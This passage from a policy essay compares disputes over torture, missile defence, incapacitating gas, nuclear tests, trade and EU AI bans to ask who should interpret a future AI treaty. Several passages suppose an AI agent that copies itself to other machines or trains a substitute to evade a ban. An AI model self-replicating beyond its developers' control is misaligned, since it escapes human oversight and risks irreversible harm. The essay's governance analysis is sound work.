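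Because reasons alone would not stop a dangerous test, the council could also give countries outside it a few seats with the power to block a permission but not to grant one. If those countries chose their own representatives, and the representatives could read the classified evidence, the people most exposed to a mistake would have some protection before it happened. The two founders would dislike this because a small state could delay a test they both wanted. They might accept it if each block had a time limit.

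A world court might have a stronger moral claim to obedience than a two-member council and still prevent less harm. Suppose the court identifies 95 per cent of dangerous tests in the United States and China, but developers there obey only 40 per cent of its rulings. It would prevent 38 per cent of those tests. If the council identifies only 80 per cent but developers obey 90 per cent of its rulings, it would prevent 72 per cent.

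The court could prevent more dangerous tests than the council if enough of the work spreads beyond the two countries. Suppose developers elsewhere ignore the council but obey 80 per cent of the court's rulings, because their governments helped to create it. The court then prevents 76 per cent of the dangerous tests outside the two countries, while the council prevents none. Once about 31 per cent of all dangerous tests take place outside the two countries, the court prevents more overall. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the moral case for giving other countries a say in the rules can become a practical one as those countries gain the ability to break them.

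## What other prohibitions with several interpreters show

Only real disputes show how often people tolerate an arrangement, though invented figures can show how it might fail. The laws on torture, missile defence, chemical weapons, nuclear tests, trade and AI have all had several interpreters. In each case it matters which reading people followed while the interpreters disagreed, and who suffered as a result.

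### A secret reading and a public one

The UN Convention against Torture of 1984 contains one of the clearest red lines in international law. Under its second article, no exceptional circumstance, including war, can justify torture. But its definition of torture requires "severe" pain or suffering without specifying how severe, so other bodies have had to decide. A UN committee of ten experts reviews what states do, the European Court of Human Rights applies a similar ban in its own convention, and war crimes tribunals have tried individuals for torture. Governments also tell their own officials what the word means.

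The European Court broadened its view of torture over time. In 1978 it held that five British interrogation techniques used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. In 1999 it ruled that French police had tortured a man they repeatedly beat in custody, and said it would in future count as torture some acts it had once called only inhuman. It relied partly on the UN definition of torture, so one interpreter was drawing on another's text.

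The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the American executive branch, moved in the other direction. The CIA was interrogating Abu Zubaydah, a suspected al-Qaeda leader, and wanted to know whether its proposed methods would break the American law that implements the Convention. The office answered on 1 August in *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002). A second memorandum, signed the same day, defined torture in general. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, was its main drafter, according to an ethics report by the Department of Justice.

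In that second memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that torture "covers only extreme acts", according to a summary of the Department of Justice report. Physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. An interrogator also broke the law only if causing severe pain was his "precise objective", a test that the office repeated in a letter to the White House counsel on the same day. An interrogator who knew he would cause such pain but wanted only information could therefore escape liability. The memorandum also argued that necessity or self-defence could justify methods that did break the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which catalogues the office's opinions. The Convention was written to exclude this kind of weighing, and de Boer feared that national lawyers would bring it back.

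The office's lawyers also cited the European Court's 1978 judgment, because it had put harsh treatment below the threshold of torture. They had more precedents to choose from because there were several interpreters.

For 22 months no outside body could contest the definition, because none had seen it. The memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004, and the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel withdrew it within weeks. The office's replacement, *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, called torture abhorrent to American values and international norms and dropped the comparison with organ failure. But it stated in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about particular techniques would have been the same under the new standard. The office approved the main techniques again in 2005, and officials could rely on its interrogation opinions until President Obama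 barred them from doing so in January 2009.

Other interpreters did reject the narrow definition. The Yugoslavia tribunal considered it in a 2007 appeal and declined to follow it. In 2014 the European Court found that the CIA's treatment of Abu Zubaydah amounted to torture, and that Poland shared responsibility because it had hosted the secret prison. These rulings probably made it harder for other governments to copy the American definition, but a leak and a change of president did more to change American practice than any foreign court. The rulings also came too late to protect Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA waterboarded at least 83 times in August 2002, or Gul Rahman, who died in a CIA prison in Afghanistan that November, probably of cold.

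An earlier American reinterpretation turned out differently, largely because it was public. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could have against each other's long-range missiles. Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, depended on such weapons.

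On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced a new interpretation on national television. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the "narrow" reading, which both governments had followed, included space-based lasers in the ban on testing. The "broad" reading allowed the United States to develop and test space-based systems that used "other physical principles", such as lasers and particle beams, but not to deploy them.

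The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended the broad reading in a study for Congress in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that he found this reading "fully justified" by the text and the negotiating history, even though some of President Nixon's officials had implied to the Senate in 1972 that the narrow reading was right. He also described an even broader reading, which would have allowed deployment too, but did not endorse it.

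The minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed with him. In a study summarised in the CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, they argued that the Soviet Union had always allowed itself such tests and wanted to deny them to the United States. They thought the narrow reading would turn Reagan's programme into endless research. That would be a real drawback if they were right about the Soviet threat, but it was a reason to change the treaty rather than evidence of what it meant.

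The broad reading never governed American tests. Within days of McFarlane's announcement, Reagan decided to keep the programme within the narrow reading for the time being, and Congress later refused to pay for tests that went beyond it. In May 1988, when the Senate approved a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it added a condition requiring the United States to interpret that treaty as the President and Senate had both understood it at ratification. On 13 July 1993, the acting head of the American arms control agency informed the Senate that the Clinton administration accepted the narrow reading, in a letter that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints. The dispute took almost eight years to settle but left no obvious harm to repair.

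The Senate had an advantage because Congress controlled the money for the tests. The UN committee on torture had no similar power over the CIA. The settlement also had limits. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the administration that gave up the broad reading also sought agreement on a boundary between strategic defences, which the treaty limited, and defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not. The boundary it proposed would have let its own shorter-range programme continue as designed. In June 2002 the United States left the treaty and was no longer bound by it under any reading.

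### Nineteen years to narrow an exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals as weapons but permits them for certain purposes if the types and quantities suit those purposes. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Everyone accepts that this allows police to use tear gas. On a permissive reading, the word "including" shows that law enforcement is wider than riot control, so police may also use drugs that make people unconscious. On a strict reading, an aerosol of such a drug is too dangerous for any police operation.

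In October 2002, Russia's security services acted on the permissive reading, or at least without accepting the strict one. More than 40 Chechen separatists had seized over 900 hostages in a Moscow theatre and wired the building with explosives. After three days, the security services pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the theatre. No bombs went off, and more than 730 hostages got out. About 125 others died, not counting those the attackers had shot.

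The survivors and bereaved families took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) under the right to life, not the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Russian government argued that it had calculated the dose for an average person and that some deaths were unavoidable. Its experts found no "direct causal link" between the gas and the deaths. The court called it unthinkable that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died almost simultaneously of existing illnesses. Even so, it ruled that using the gas was not disproportionate, because an explosion could have killed nearly everyone. It found that Russia had breached the right to life by planning the rescue poorly and failing to investigate adequately.

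That was a defensible reading of the right to life, but it gave little guidance on the chemical weapons treaty. The court did not know what the gas was, because the security services had withheld the formula from Russian courts and investigators. British government scientists later found traces of two drugs related to fentanyl on survivors' clothing.

The treaty's members, who meet each year as a conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), ruled on the question only in 2021. The OPCW's scientific board had reported in 2018 that drugs such as fentanyl, which doctors can use safely, "can have a very low safety margin when delivered as an aerosol". One reason is that a gas spreads unevenly, so somebody near a vent may receive a fatal dose before somebody across the hall falls asleep. The board also noted that earlier police uses had caused deaths and permanent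 injuries, so the members learned of the danger partly from harm that had already happened.

In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the Conference of the States Parties declared that such use was inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. The conference usually decides by consensus, but Switzerland, in a statement published in 2022, regretted that consensus did not seem possible and requested a vote after "many years of discussions". The vote took place more than 19 years after the siege, with 85 in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions (OPCW, *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2021).

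The decision won 89 per cent of the votes cast for or against it, but its supporters made up only 44 per cent of the treaty's 193 members. China and Russia voted against it, while India, Indonesia and Pakistan abstained. China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan together have about two-fifths of the world's people. The disagreement continued after the vote. Two days later Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not specify which of some 10,000 substances it covered.

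The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, because police forces need to know what they may stock. But a closed list would have been easy to evade, since a chemist can slightly alter a fentanyl molecule to make a drug that isn't listed. The members instead defined the forbidden act by how the drug spreads and what it affects, and asked the scientific board to keep the subject under review. The drafters of a ban on AI self-replication also have to choose between a closed list and a broader definition, because an agent could train a close substitute for itself.

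The decision covers only the use of these drugs as aerosols in law enforcement, and the OPCW (2021) explained that the decision does not address their use for other permitted purposes. A state that voted against this reading can still claim that a majority cannot bind it to a new interpretation. An interior ministry that rejects the decision may keep the gas, although the decision makes another gas attack on hostages harder to defend.

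### An agreed meaning and disputed facts

The history of the nuclear test ban somewhat supports the pluralists, at least on questions of meaning. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one. During the talks, the nuclear powers disagreed about tests that release less energy than an ordinary bomb. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the United States, Britain, France and Russia all wanted to keep some low-yield explosions. China feared that it lacked the technology for them and wanted to forbid any test that released nuclear energy. Although China wanted to deny its rivals an advantage, its reading was close to the one that prevailed.

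Most governments chose not to define the obligation more closely in the text. A document from the talks, in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, describes the nuclear powers' attempt to agree among themselves instead on which small tests to allow. The conference chairman would then have read their understanding into the record as supposedly authoritative. The document's author doubted that this understanding would bind other countries.

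The permissive plan did not last. In August 1995 President Clinton announced, in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, that the United States would seek a "zero yield" treaty with no allowance for small explosions. By late October Britain, France and Russia had also agreed to this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Status of Negotiations*. All five powers now understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). They agreed on this reading without a court imposing it, but they did so while still negotiating the treaty, when each could have refused to sign. That gave them a stronger reason to agree than interpreters of a finished treaty usually have.

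Their agreement on meaning has not prevented a dispute about facts. In 2019 the American government reported only "concerns" about Chinese activities, without finding a violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. On 6 February 2026 the American under-secretary of state for arms control, DiNanno (2026), alleged in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. He also repeated an American finding that Russia had conducted tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Both countries deny testing, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

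DiNanno added that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches seismometers. The treaty's monitoring network can reliably identify explosions above about 500 tonnes of TNT. On the American account, China could therefore have carried out tests that the network could not clearly identify.

According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), the network detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were too weak for its analysts to determine the cause. An American official interpreted a recording from a station in Kazakhstan as a probable explosion and ruled out mining and earthquakes. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive.

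China has drawn too strong a conclusion from the same data. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song argued that the accusation was "completely groundless" because the network had found no event consistent with a nuclear test. But the network cannot identify such small explosions, so finding no such event does not rule out a test. Each government has an interest in its own interpretation, and the neutral body lacks the evidence to choose between them.

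An on-site inspection might have settled the question in 2020, but inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so. The United States is one of them. Its Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Much of the physical evidence that inspectors might have found has since decayed.

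A final interpreter of the word "explosion" would not help here. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other groups suggested that the nuclear powers adopt measures at their old test sites to reassure one another, but some states dismissed the idea as premature. In May 2026, more than two decades later, the United States, Britain and France called for a similar effort to detect tests "of any yield", according to the Arms Control Association.

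For now the five powers say they observe the strict reading, but each judges its own tests. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and Russia has warned that it would follow any American nuclear test with one of its own. A shared reading has not been enough to reassure the rivals. If a country learns how to build a better warhead from a secret explosion, a later ruling cannot undo what it learned.

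### When the final interpreter cannot sit

Constitutionalists could reply that these disputes lasted so long because nobody had the final say on interpretation. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a final interpreter but no longer has one.

A WTO panel first decides whether a country has broken its trade commitments. The losing country may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. After an appeal, the ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. For more than two decades, this system was about the closest international law came to a world court with compulsory jurisdiction.

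But WTO members fill vacant seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States did so repeatedly, under presidents of both parties. It complained that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines, ruled on questions nobody had asked, and treated its own decisions as binding precedents. These complaints deserved consideration, because a final interpreter that can enlarge its own role is a known danger. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had one member left and could take no new cases. That member's term ended a year later.

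The loss of its appeals court made the WTO's decision rule far more permissive. A panel ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and no one can hear the appeal, so a country that loses can appeal "into the void" and carry on as before. Indonesia appealed in 2022 after a panel upheld the EU's complaint about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States itself appealed in early 2023 against rulings on its steel and aluminium tariffs.

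In April 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and other members created a partial replacement for the Appellate Body by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, who decided their first case in 2022. This suits countries that want to be bound, but neither Indonesia nor the United States has joined. Seven years after the Appellate Body stopped work, exporters can still suffer losses they will not recover, because WTO remedies normally apply only to the future. The harm is mostly financial, however, and governments can negotiate over it.

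An AI treaty with the same rules would be more dangerous. Suppose a treaty court had to approve the copying test, but the company's regulator could appeal and let the test continue during the appeal. One government could disable the court by blocking its appointments, and every disputed test would go ahead. If disputed tests instead stayed suspended until the court could hear the case, a government would gain much less by disabling the court, at least if its own companies wanted to run such tests.

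### Regulators under one court

The EU has so far kept the hierarchy that constitutionalists favour. Article 5 of its AI Act bans certain practices throughout the Union, including social scoring, some manipulative systems, most inference of people's emotions at work or school, and most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. National authorities enforce the bans, national courts review their decisions, and the European Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the bans.

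The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published its guidelines two days later. The guidelines are not binding, but they settle some practical questions. For example, a call centre may not infer workers' emotions from their voices, but the ban does not cover inferring emotions from what they write, because text is not biometric data. National powers to impose fines began only in August 2025, so for six months companies faced little prospect of a penalty under the Act itself.

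No clear case has emerged of two national authorities issuing opposite rulings on Article 5, but a Hungarian law came close to forcing a dispute. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Much depended on whether the identification counted as "real-time", because Article 5 does not forbid police to identify people from recordings long afterwards. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a short delay would not avoid the ban. But people had to decide whether to risk marching in Budapest that June before any European court had ruled, and a later ruling would come too late for anyone who had stayed home.

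Authorities did diverge over AI under an older law, the EU's data protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The other EU regulators applied the same law but did not issue such an order, though they set up a joint task force two weeks later. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.

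This is a good example of what pluralists hope for. One strict interpreter noticed problems that the others had not acted on, the company changed its product beyond Italy, and the episode took about four weeks. A mistaken ban would have deprived Italians of a chatbot for a month. But the order protected only people in Italy, and it would not have protected them from an agent that could spread there from another member state.

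EU legislators have since added a ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked images of real people. It has applied since 2 December 2026, so authorities have had no time to disagree about it. They may soon have to decide how far the ban applies to general image generators that some users misuse. A later ruling may not remove pictures that have already spread.

### Who could act during the dispute

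| Subject | Interpreters | Reading followed meanwhile | Time to settle | Harm beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | UN committee, international courts, US executive | Permissive, inside the CIA | 22 months for the definition, over six years for the approvals | At least one death, lasting injuries |
| Missile defence | US executive, US Senate, Soviet Union | Strict | Almost eight years | None obvious |
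| Narcotic gas | Each state, the treaty's members; the European Court under another treaty | Each state's own | Over 19 years, with Russia still objecting | About 125 deaths |
| Nuclear tests | Each state; a monitoring body on the facts | Strict in public, disputed in secret | Meaning agreed by 1996; facts of 2020 still disputed | Any weapons knowledge gained |
| Trade | Panels, member states, the Appellate Body until 2019 | That of the country that appeals | Unsettled after seven years | Past losses of trade |
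| AI practices in the EU | National authorities and courts, Commission, European Court of Justice | That of the authority or user concerned | No conflicting rulings yet | Lost chances to protest, leaked images |

The body that controlled the activity usually followed its own reading, whatever the other interpreters thought. The CIA controlled its own prisons, and Russia's security services controlled their own gas. American missile tests were the main exception, because the Pentagon could not pay for them without funding from Congress. In the case of the copying agent, a treaty body would be in something like Congress's position if it could cut off the company's supply of computing. If it could only publish its objections, it would be in the position of the UN committee on torture.

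Pluralists can point out that stricter readings on torture, narcotic gas and nuclear tests became more accepted even though no single court had the final say. This is some evidence that criticism from several directions can make a standard stricter. It is weaker evidence that having several interpreters caused the change, because other factors contributed. A press leak led to the withdrawal of the American definition of torture, and China's self-interest helped to produce the strict test ban. In the gas case, the treaty members' most memorable evidence was the deaths in Moscow.

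Secrecy delayed correction more than disagreement did. The Senate could contest the broad reading of the missile treaty from the day McFarlane announced it, but foreign courts did not learn of the definition they might have criticised for almost two years. The European Court ruled on the gas used in Moscow without knowing its formula, and the seismic network cannot show what happens inside a test chamber in China. Another interpreter would have helped in these cases only if it could have obtained the evidence.

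The WTO's experience should worry constitutionalists, but final interpreters don't always fail. The European Court of Justice has had the last word on EU law for decades, even though some governments resent it. Unlike at the WTO, a single government cannot empty the court by refusing to replace its judges. The governments would have to leave every seat vacant, and sitting judges stay on until their successors take over. Leaving the EU also harms a country far more than ignoring a trade ruling does.

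### The limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to establish how often an arrangement fails. None of these six disputes between interpreters has led to a global catastrophe, but even if they were a fair and independent sample, that record would be compatible with risks that no government should accept. If each dispute had a 39 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of six in a row without one would still be 0.61⁶, or about 5 per cent.

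The sample is also biased toward disputes that people fought over in public. Cases where interpreters quietly agreed tend to go unrecorded, so the sample probably exaggerates how often readings conflict. It may also understate how often officials secretly adopt a permissive reading. The American definition of torture is in the comparison only because somebody leaked the memorandum containing it, and any similar memorandum that stayed secret would be missing.

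Events in these cases also moved much more slowly than AI does. ChatGPT has been public for four years, less than a quarter of the time it took to settle how to interpret the prohibition on narcotic gas. Reagan's space weapons needed years of design and several budget votes before anyone could test them, which gave the Senate time to object. An AI agent could copy itself to another machine in minutes. But interpreters can move faster too. Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT within months of its release, and critics found the main faults in OpenAI's perplexity proposal in less than two weeks.

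AI is in some ways easier to supervise than these older activities. AI companies keep detailed logs, and a few have let outside evaluators work in their offices, whereas the CIA never let any work in its secret prisons. An independent chemist in the Russian command post would have made the European Court's task much easier.

The biggest difference from catastrophic AI harms is that none of the six disputes involved a single act that could cause a global, irreversible loss. A small nuclear test might start an arms race that ends in such a loss, but other governments would still have years to respond. After the Moscow siege, survivors and the families of the dead were able to bring a case, which a court heard nine years later.
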